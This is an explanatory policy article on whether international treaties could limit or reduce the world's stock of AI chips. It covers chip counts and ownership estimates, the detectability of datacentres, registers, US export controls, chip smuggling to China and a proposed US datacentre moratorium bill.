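# Limiting the supply of AI chips by treaty, and whether chips already in datacentres could be withdrawn

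## What it would mean to reduce the world's stock of AI chips

AI chips are processors designed to carry out the huge numbers of simple, simultaneous calculations that artificial intelligence requires. Companies use them to train AI models from data and then to run the finished models for users, which is called inference. Because the most capable models require very large numbers of these chips, some researchers who consider advanced AI dangerous have proposed treaties to limit the chips. Most policy so far restricts who may buy new ones. A treaty that reduced the stock would go further, because states would have to give up, or put out of use, chips that companies have already bought and installed.

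### What the chips do

Nvidia's datacentre GPUs are the best-known AI chips; Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do the same job. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts the price of Nvidia's H100 at $34,000 on its release in 2022. It also reports that a single chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load and that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025.

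A limit on AI chips needs a definition of an AI chip and a unit of measurement. The definition is a little fuzzy because there is no clear boundary between AI chips and other advanced chips, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The report is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt work on AI far more capable than people. They write that, for now, an inspector could recognise an AI chip by its components for multiplying matrices and its large amount of high-bandwidth memory, which is fast and expensive.

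The stock of AI chips is usually measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, calculates these by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Real performance can differ from these theoretical peaks, but H100-equivalents are still a much better basis for a treaty than a count of chips, because a state required to give up half its chips by number would hand over the oldest half.

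Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, running at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, need 7.3 days for 10^22 FLOP and two years for 10^24. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's figures, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At the same speed per chip, sixteen H100s would need a thousand years for that, and 100,000 would need about two months.

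The chips also have to be close together, or at least connected by very fast links, because they constantly exchange intermediate results during training. Scher and colleagues note that, with 2025 methods, training needs so much more bandwidth between chips than inference does that a cluster with slow cables could run models but not train large ones. Companies have therefore built larger and larger single sites. By Epoch AI's count, the largest held about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and about 760,000 in late May 2026.

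Running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, that a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Serving everyone who wants to use the model takes many more. OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that inference for around a billion users took roughly half of the company's computing that year. A deep cut in the number of chips would therefore hit both new training and everyday services, but a small group with a copy of an existing model could keep using it.

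### Why new chips are easier to control than old ones

AI chip production depends on very few firms. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest features onto silicon. TSMC, mostly in Taiwan, uses them to fabricate nearly all leading AI chips, and also packages the chips, joining each processor to its memory. The high-bandwidth memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The main exception is Huawei, whose chips come from a separate Chinese manufacturing chain and made up about 6 per cent of the total in 2025, according to Epoch AI. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a web supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for a halt, estimates that even an advanced country would probably need more than a decade to copy the whole chain.

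Inspectors who wanted to count new chips would therefore know which sites to monitor. Once a chip is sold, its owner can resell it, smuggle it or install it in any building with enough power, and Barnett judges tracking new production "considerably easier" than tracking chips already sold and distributed. American export controls have run into this problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls depend on someone being able to check, after the sale, who is using a chip and for what, but provide no way to do so.

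### Limits on use, on production and on the stock

A treaty could limit what people do with chips, how many new ones factories make, or how many exist. Discussions often run these together.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early example of a draft treaty that limits how chips are used. It would have banned AI systems whose development took more than 10^24 FLOP and required states to regulate any above 10^21. (Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as the ban allowed.) States would have reported the amount and location of their large concentrations of hardware and let outsiders verify the reports. But the draft did not require anyone to give up chips, so a state could have withdrawn on six months' notice with all its hardware ready to use.

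The clearest proposal for limiting production is the "Chip Production Moratorium" in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), under which fabrication plants worldwide would stop making new AI chips. Rivals could check this without trusting each other, since satellite images and electricity data show whether a plant is operating. Barnett and colleagues think controlling existing chips would help but might not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades, provided the moratorium came soon enough.

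That proviso has become harder to meet. The computing capacity that chip designers add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If it had always grown at that rate, about 84 per cent of the capacity ever sold would be less than two years old. AI hardware generally lasts several years, so a freeze on production today would leave nearly all the present stock in service for some time.

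Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unsupervised chips, so existing chips would still matter even if new ones soon outnumbered them. By the same reasoning, the effect of a cut depends on how many chips remain. If OpenAI lost nine-tenths of the capacity it used at the end of 2025, it would still have the equivalent of 174,000 H100s. If these were in one place and used for nothing else, they could repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in about five weeks. Removing most chips would slow research and leave less capacity for services, but by itself it would not prevent the largest companies from doing a run of that size.

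Few proposals go as far as removing chips from the world's stock. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the enforcement measures in eight proposals for AI agreements under three tasks: supervising the chips in monitored facilities, steering new chips into such facilities, and finding the existing chips that remain outside. Its catalogue includes production caps and remote kill-switches, but has no category for surrendering or destroying chips that a state has declared.

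### Five things a treaty could do with an installed chip

A treaty could require owners of installed chips to allow inspection of them where they are, move them, switch them off under seal, hand them over to a custodian, or destroy them. These options differ in what an inspector has to check and in breakout time, which is how long a party that leaves or breaks the agreement needs to regain what it gave up.

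Inspection in place changes the least for the owner, who can keep using the chip, but it requires the most work from the inspector, who has to establish what the chip is computing. Scher and colleagues propose combining resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work to check the declarations. A government can end the arrangement in a day by sending the inspectors home, and its breakout time is then only the length of the forbidden training run.

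Moving chips into a few declared datacentres, the core of MIRI's draft, lets inspectors watch many of them at once. The owner can still use the chips remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors must confirm that the chips that arrive at the new site are the same ones that left the old one, and that none went missing on the way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) suggests checking the location and owner of random samples of chips throughout their lives, using cameras and identity numbers that are hard to forge. Moving chips within the same country does not lengthen the breakout time by much, because the government can take over the new building. But it does make the chips easier for other states to watch and, as a last resort, to disable.

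To verify that chips are switched off, inspectors need only check whether they are getting electricity. Scher and Thiergart (2025) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that outsiders can check this for a whole datacentre from the site's power draw, what they know of its backup generators, and perhaps thermal images. If the operator unplugs only some of the servers, inspectors will probably need cameras or visits. A hundred thousand chips at full load draw about 100 megawatts before cooling and other overheads, so a large restart would be hard to hide. Seals on cabinets and power connections would add evidence of tampering; the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities. But a state that no longer cares about being caught can break the seals and restore the power quickly, so the measure mostly gives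 its rivals warning. Barnett regards switching chips off as a last resort because it also ends the economic benefit of running existing models.

Surrender means transferring the chip to another party, perhaps an international agency or a neutral country. The inspector compares serial numbers with a register, tests whether the chips work and are of the declared type (a state has a strong incentive to hand over faulty ones), and afterwards guards the store. If the store is abroad, the former owner cannot get the chips back without the custodian's consent, whereas a warehouse at home offers little more protection than a seal. The parties can still reverse a surrender by agreement, though the chips lose value in storage. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it.

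Of these steps, only destruction removes a chip permanently. The inspector has to confirm that what goes into the shredder is a real, declared chip and that nobody salvages its parts. MIRI's draft provides for approved methods of destruction and a certificate. It counts a broken chip as a working one until that certificate exists, so that a state cannot hide chips by reporting them as scrap. A country can still replace the chips it destroyed for as long as factories keep producing them. Scher and colleagues suggest that rebuilding might take a decade or more if the supply chain were destroyed along with the chips. Existing models would survive the destruction of the chips. The largest openly available ones take up about a terabyte, and Barnett calls the verified deletion of a trained model an unsolved problem.

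None of the five measures touches a chip that its owner has kept off the register.

### The case for limiting chips, and the doubts

Supporters fear that AI systems much more capable than people could escape human control, possibly causing human extinction. Many also worry about misuse, war between states racing for an advantage, and the power such systems would give their owners. They focus on chips because these are physical objects, whereas ideas and software spread easily. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of expensive chips, which come from a few factories and use as much electricity as a small city. Rival governments can count these chips, and a government that doubts the danger today may still want to be able to act on it later. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that the task gets harder every month as chips spread and methods improve.

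Judging by the arithmetic, the most serious doubt concerns those improving methods. Barnett reports estimates that they reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by between threefold and sixtyfold a year. Progress at those rates would cancel a 90 per cent cut in chips in about two years at the low end and seven months at the high end. This is why most such plans also restrict research, which is harder to police and much less popular. Developers are also learning to train models across scattered sites, and to get better results by letting a finished model work for longer on each problem. Either trend could weaken a limit designed around large training clusters. Removing chips would also deprive people of services they use, governments might refuse to let foreigners into military datacentres, and a state could use the systems for tracking chips and researchers against its own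 citizens. Even Scher and colleagues do not propose removal. They accept that destroying chips would lengthen breakout times, but because they think inspectors can track chips and verify their use, they do not think the extra time clearly justifies shutting all of them off.

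## How many AI chips exist, and how many can be found

Before states could agree to reduce their AI chips, they would have to know roughly how many there are and where they are. The best public figures come from Epoch AI, and Koopmanschap and Barten used them in July 2026 to judge whether anyone could enforce an agreement on AI. These figures give a world total of 20.2 million chips. Of these, 15.7 million belong to named companies, 1.12 million to Chinese customers counted as a group, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. About 15 per cent of the total stood in large datacentres with confirmed locations.

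Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they are H100-equivalents. Their total matches the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives for all capacity sold by the end of 2025. Around 20 million physical chips had also shipped by then, so the mislabelling makes little difference to the total. It matters more for the figures for each owner, since some owners have much newer chips than others.

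The total of 20 million H100-equivalents is also nearly a year old. The stock tripled during 2025. If quarterly additions have kept doubling every nine months, cumulative sales would have reached about 40 million by the end of September 2026 and would reach about 50 million by the end of the year. Some of the chips sold are always not yet in use, because new chips can spend a quarter or two with server assemblers and installers. Epoch AI roughly estimates that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million were operating at the end of 2025. A treaty that covered only working datacentres would have missed at least 4 million at that point.

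### Who owns them

By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the stock of AI chips at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google had the largest holding, about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which almost 4 million were its own TPUs (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic, which train some of the leading models, rent nearly all of their chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a rented chip as the property of the cloud company that provides it. This is probably the right choice for a treaty about hardware, since the owner is the one who could hand the chip over. But the owner's nationality does not determine where the chip is, and American cloud companies often build datacentres abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* separately uses customs records to trace chips to the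 countries where they end up. It finds that 72 per cent of the capacity delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including what China makes itself.

China's share is the hardest to estimate. Koopmanschap and Barten report 1.12 million H100-equivalents, about 5.5 per cent of the total, but this excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would raise China's holding by more than half. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a higher figure of 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, largely because it also counts capacity that Chinese companies rent remotely. China's total can therefore more than double depending on whether chips are counted by who owns them, who rents them or which country hosts them, and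 negotiators would have to agree on that before debating the numbers.

### How the count is made

Chip companies do not consistently disclose how many chips they sell, so estimates start from revenue. For Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips by capacity, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales takes the company's computing hardware revenue ($102.3 billion in the year to January 2025), splits it among the types of chip, and divides by their average prices. The figures for Google's TPUs come from the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies the chips. The figures for Amazon's Trainium chips rest on more indirect evidence, and Epoch AI has the least confidence in them.

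The next step is to assign the chips to owners. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its datacentre revenue. Financial analysts have published guesses at how that half divides, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip owners tests these against each customer's capital spending. Analysts had put Meta at about 11 per cent of Nvidia's datacentre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's spending. The researchers thought this unlikely during a building boom and raised the share to about 13 per cent.

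The figure of 15.7 million chips "traced" to an owner is weaker than it sounds, because it comes mostly from a model that divides up sales using whatever the sellers and buyers chose to publish, rather than from following particular chips from the factory to a building. The count also leaves out chips from smaller designers and stock that the makers have not yet sold. It does not subtract chips that owners have scrapped, though these are probably few because most of the capacity is so new.

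Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence intervals for most chip types extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. In January 2026 it raised its estimate of the computing capacity of Google's TPUs by 36 per cent, although the estimated number of TPUs rose by only 5 per cent. In March, after Amazon disclosed some volumes, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the number of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, according to its *Changelog* for chip sales. In April it found that it had in effect counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, which had inflated its world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent, according to its *Changelog* for chip owners. A similar error in a treaty's baseline would carry over into any percentage cut.

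Much of this uncertainty would probably disappear if governments could demand the sales ledgers of Nvidia, Broadcom and Amazon, which contain the true numbers. Huawei is harder to check because its ledgers are in China and a rival would have to trust them. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024 (Epoch AI, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*), and American officials expected it to make no more than about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. But *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, could make more than a million processors with a few per cent of its advanced capacity, and that the real limit is high-bandwidth memory. About 13 million stacks of this memory had entered China, mostly from Samsung, which would be enough for 1.6 million of the newer Ascend 910C chips.

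The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because stockpiled memory has yet to be made into finished chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. Even the high figure would not change the world total much, but it could double China's share, which is what the Americans would care about most in a treaty between the United States and China.

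### From sales to buildings

The ownership figures do not show where the chips are, so researchers have to look for datacentres. The figure of 15 per cent for the share located this way is out of date. It comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. By late November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. If all 99 had the same density as the five largest, about 1,100 per megawatt, they would hold about 17 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the datacentre database puts the located share at 46 per cent of all deployed capacity on 3 December 2026. The 90 per cent interval is wide, from 30 to 79 per cent, partly because the world total is uncertain.

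The share of AI chips that had been located tripled in about a year, even as the total number of chips grew fast. The earlier figure seems to have reflected how long a small team had been searching more than how many chips could be found.

The team learns of most sites from news reports, company announcements and databases, and finds some by accident while studying a neighbouring site. It then checks satellite images for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish a large datacentre from a warehouse or factory. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, the team searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. It confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with a known Amazon datacentre in Indiana. Local permits also help, because backup generators pollute the air and the owner usually has to declare their number and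 capacity.

The researchers estimate the number of chips in a datacentre from its cooling equipment. The size and number of the cooling units indicate how much heat the building can shed, and therefore how much power its computers can draw. Dividing that power by the power each chip needs gives the number of chips. The researchers usually have to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly what a permit stated. At Microsoft's site in Wisconsin, they first mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI thinks about 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

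Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, where permits are often online. Epoch AI also warns that the many datacentres below 100 megawatts could together hold significant capacity. A good part of the missing half is therefore probably in smaller datacentres, outside the United States, or both. These are mostly ordinary commercial sites rather than secret ones. Nobody has yet had a reason to look them up, and a treaty would require their owners to declare them.

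### What can be found at each size

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a facility could be before the known ways of finding it failed. They call the size at which an enforcement measure stops working its "enforcement breaking point". The table lists their findings alongside the time a facility of each size would need for two training runs, again assuming that chips run at half their peak speed. The first run, of 10^24 FLOP, is the largest that MIRI's draft treaty would allow. The second is the same size as Grok 4's training run.

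| H100-equivalents | Power | Can outsiders find it? | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for a run like Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes, and it is difficult to hide | 3 hours | 2 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly, if nobody is hiding it | 28 hours | 19 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Much less reliably | 12 days | 16 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Not from its appearance or power use | 4 months | 160 years |

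A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs an industrial cooling plant that few buildings of its size have. One with 1,000 has equipment on the roof or in the yard like that of a hospital or a hotel, and one with 100 has nothing distinctive to see. Electricity records also become less useful as facilities get smaller. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out to a utility, although some factories and cryptocurrency mines have one too. But millions of American businesses use about as much power as 100 H100s. There are also many more small datacentres to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of between 335 and 1,325 datacentres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

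The experimental evidence for a limit near 10 megawatts is thin. It comes from a test of a program for recognising datacentres in satellite images, published in 2025 by Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher. The program found every datacentre above 10 megawatts in its test sample, but missed all of the smaller ones, of which there were only four, drawing between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample included no datacentres between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the test cannot show where in that range detection begins to fail. How often such a program mistakes ordinary buildings for datacentres would matter just as much in a worldwide search, because even a low rate of false alarms would send inspectors to thousands of wrong addresses.

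Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 rests on this single piece of open research. They think it shows that it is possible to detect a facility of that size, but not how small a facility could be and still be found. Intelligence agencies may do better, particularly if they combine images with informants, sales records and interviews, but deliberate hiding would make detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not fully rule out a hidden facility of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, and they say this question needs much more study. They also leave aside legal and commercial obstacles, how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and what would happen after someone found a violation. Most of these would make a real search harder than the technical analysis suggests.

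Even with generous allowances, a search could not be expected to find clusters as small as the proposed treaties would require. Three of the eight proposals surveyed set a cluster size at which monitoring or licensing would begin. MIRI's threshold is sixteen H100s. The other two are 10^17 and 10^18 operations per second, or about 50 and 500 H100s at peak 8-bit speed. All three are at least twenty times smaller than the smallest facility that outsiders could expect to find.

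### Why hidden chips are the first problem to get out of hand

Enforcement involves three tasks: supervising monitored chips, steering new chips into monitored facilities, and finding chips outside those facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because dangerous training will come to need less computing.

In a monitored facility, a lower limit costs more to enforce but changes little else. Inspectors already watch every chip and can cut the power to the whole building if they no longer trust their instruments. New chips still come from a handful of factories, whose output governments can track or, as a last resort, stop. In time, a cheat might be able to exceed a lower limit with simpler chips made in simpler factories, but a chip factory would still be larger and easier to find than the datacentre it supplied. The difficulty grows much faster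 with hidden chips, because as the limit falls, inspectors have to look for a smaller facility that more buildings could contain.

The lowest estimate Barnett reports is that training methods become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10,000 H100s today would need about 1,100 in two years, and the facility required for it would go from mostly detectable to very hard to find.

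If every new chip went into a monitored facility, nobody could add to the hidden stock after the agreement began, so the search for hidden chips would only have to succeed once, at the start. Any chips that stayed hidden would age and break down like other hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner could be traced with more work, leaving something like a million unaccounted for as a rough upper limit on the hidden stock.

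This ceiling is not very reassuring, because a million H100s in one place could repeat Grok 4's training run in about six days. It is also no larger than the double-counting error of April 2026, so nobody can really tell from the public data whether a million chips are missing or none. But any missing chips are probably scattered among many small owners, most of whom are not hiding anything.

Barnett worries about this scattering, and thinks that the widespread proliferation of AI chips "might be effectively irreversible". He argues that chips in a secret government facility would be easier to recover, because a government that changed its mind could give access to them, though this would take a great deal of political will. Smuggled chips, he says, leave no formal records for investigators to follow, and some states may refuse to take part in tracking. Others may stockpile chips because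 they expect a ban, or keep them in military datacentres closed to foreigners. If only a few states held out, pressure or the threat of force might deal with them, but the whole scheme would fail if too many chips were untracked.

Barnett accepts that most capacity is still in relatively few large datacentres, and the five largest owners hold a growing share of the total. But the capacity held by everyone else is growing too. At the end of 2025 it was 29 per cent of the total, or about 5.9 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as the whole world had a year earlier. Nvidia also said that customers outside the largest group led its growth in the quarter to January 2026. A government that wanted to keep the option of collecting these chips would do better to start a register now than to wait until it had decided on a treaty.

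### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Tracking chips through a register has a clear advantage over searching for buildings. A datacentre with 100 chips is much harder to detect than one with 100,000, but in both cases there are records of each chip's factory, packaging plant, buyer and address. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think the size of cluster that an agreement forbids makes little difference to tracking new chips. Thefts in transit would matter more if a small number of chips were dangerous, but the method would still work at any cluster size. Seven of the eight proposals they survey include a register of chip locations.

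Public financial disclosures were enough to assign 78 per cent of the stock to named companies, though only by estimate, when satellite images and permits had located about 15 per cent. Inspectors could also use each method to check the other. If a company had bought 500,000 chips and inspectors could find room and power for only 300,000 at its declared sites, they could ask the company about the other 200,000.

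A register works best for chips that enter it at the factory, and at the current pace of production it would soon cover most of the stock. If a register had begun in January 2026 and sales kept growing at the recent rate, it would cover about three-fifths of all the capacity ever sold by the end of that year. The other two-fifths, some 20 million H100-equivalents, had already reached buyers before January, and some of those chips have since changed hands. To find them, inspectors would have to compare the makers' sales records with the present owners' declarations, then search for the chips that were sold but not declared.

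## Export controls and the US datacentre moratorium bill: limits on new supply

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026 would stop companies from building or upgrading AI datacentres in the country. Both measures limit new supply but leave chips that are already running in place, so the existing stock would shrink only as fast as chips broke down or their owners retired them.

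### Export controls since 2022

The first American restrictions covered chipmaking equipment and particular companies, such as Huawei in 2019. In October 2022 the Commerce Department extended them to all chips above certain performance limits, and it tightened those limits a year later. Nvidia responded with the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market that complied with the rules. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, estimates that China bought almost $18 billion of H20s before April 2025, when the department began to require a licence for them too. Those chips were equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. The same money would have bought about 530,000 H100s at their release price, so the controls more than halved the computing capacity that Chinese buyers got for it.

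The US then loosened its controls. It lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, but China responded by restricting imports of the chip. On 8 December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to "approved customers" in China, according to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak speed, so it counts as one H100-equivalent.

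The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, published the details in January 2026 in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had previously refused nearly all applications to sell such chips to China. Under the new rule, they consider each application on its merits if the chip is no more powerful than roughly an H200 and the exporter certifies that the sale will not delay deliveries to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are too powerful to qualify.

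The rule also caps each product's shipments to China and Macau at half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States. This preserves an American lead in each type of chip, but it does not limit the total supply, because the cap rises as Americans buy more chips.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, argued that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". In July he told Congress that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports. By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, although Washington had cleared each of them to buy up to 100,000. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which relays a Financial Times story, attributes the gap to Chinese officials, who wanted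 the companies to keep the chips outside the mainland so that domestic chipmakers would have customers.

### Smuggled chips

Some chips that the US government would not license for export reached China anyway. The best-known estimate for 2024, by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is about 140,000 chips. They multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely volume each handled. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS (2025) also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but it calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

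Epoch AI's figure for 2024 is similar, at about 169,000 chips, and it estimates 280,000 for 2025. Many of the 2025 chips were Blackwells, so smuggled computing capacity roughly tripled while the number of chips grew by two-thirds. These figures lead to Epoch AI's middle estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, around a third of China's computing capacity. At the top of its range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's capacity.

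Epoch AI's researchers estimated the smuggled total in two ways. The first starts with chips that indictments and press investigations describe as having gone missing on the way to legitimate buyers, and gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second starts with sellers in China and gives about 700,000. The rough agreement is reassuring, but the second method borrows heavily from the CNAS model, so Epoch AI's total does not independently confirm the CNAS one. The first depends on a guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion, that investigators have detected about a quarter of the smuggling. The researchers would not be surprised if the true share were anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent.

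Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the missing capacity that investigators have documented. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. When Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed's equipment, it found only about 86,000. Nobody has publicly shown where the other 50,000 or so went, and some may never have reached China.

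The Megaspeed case is a small example of checking purchases against sites, as treaty inspectors would. The check worked because Nvidia had the sales records and could enter the buildings. Customs records are another possible check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

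The export controls include no means of recovering a chip from a Chinese datacentre, even after someone discovers that it is missing. American prosecutors can charge the people who shipped it, but selling the chips is legal inside China.

### The dispute over whether the controls worked

Supporters of the controls can point out that China received 10 per cent of the computing capacity delivered since 2022, while the United States received 72 per cent. They can also cite Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which reports that Huawei's datacentre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. On this view, the controls mostly worked despite the smuggling.

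Critics of the controls include people who want them weakened and people who want them better enforced. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years, while Chinese competitors had gained customers and an incentive to catch up. Grunewald and Fist, who want stricter enforcement, concluded that smuggling had probably been large enough to undermine the policy significantly.

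Huang's figures measure who sells chips in China, and Nvidia's share could fall even if China had far fewer chips than it would otherwise have bought. The 10 per cent figure does not show how much difference the controls made, because nobody knows what China's share would have been without them. The H20 figures are perhaps the best evidence of a direct effect, since they show Chinese companies paying a great deal for much less computing. It seems that the controls slowed China's accumulation of chips, and that smuggling made up for a substantial part of the loss.

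Export controls have changed who owns AI chips but have probably had little effect on how many exist. Demand exceeds supply, so a chip that Nvidia cannot sell in China will generally go to another buyer. The January 2026 rule is based on the same assumption, since it requires exporters to certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones.

### The chip measures in the defence bill

Congress is now trying to tighten the controls again. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill contains three measures on chips and that the House could vote within days. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had backed such measures for the first time on 3 December (Political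 Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, much as it has over arms sales. It would also extend the ban on selling the most advanced chips to "countries of concern" by 18 months, according to the office of its Senate sponsor (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). A former White House official cited by Shepardson and Freifeld says the bill would keep Blackwell chips out of China for that time. Lawfare, a website on national security law, reports that the proposal had support from both parties but that the White House's AI adviser criticised it. The MATCH Act would push American allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. The defence bill would also require licences for remote access to AI chips, a gap that a Commerce Department rule of November 2026 had already begun to close for some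 overseas datacentres.

The third measure, the Chip Security Act, is the closest American lawmakers have come to the register that a treaty would need. Its purpose is to detect smuggling, according to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, a post for an advocacy group that supports the bills. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that a company exports or transfers abroad. The department could choose from several kinds, including audits at the buyer's site and software that checks a chip's location from the delay in its replies.

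Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a year is a long time in AI, and that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, so an owner could move chips out before the auditors came. The second objection is a good one, and nuclear inspectors learned the same lesson. A more basic problem for a treaty is that the requirement covers only chips that go abroad or change hands there. If the United States keeps taking 72 per cent of new capacity, about that share of new chips would never be covered, and a chip already in a foreign datacentre would apparently not be covered until somebody moved or sold it.

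### What the moratorium bill would halt

Sanders's bill deals with chips used in the United States, which export controls don't cover. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, would ban building or upgrading AI datacentres in the United States, including work already under way, until Congress had passed certain other laws. These would have to provide for federal approval of AI products before release, protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, and set conditions on future datacentres, including no rise in household electricity bills and a local right of veto. One of them would also have to expressly end the moratorium. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) presents the bill as a way to give democracy time to catch up, and reports that more than 100 local communities had already passed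 moratoriums.

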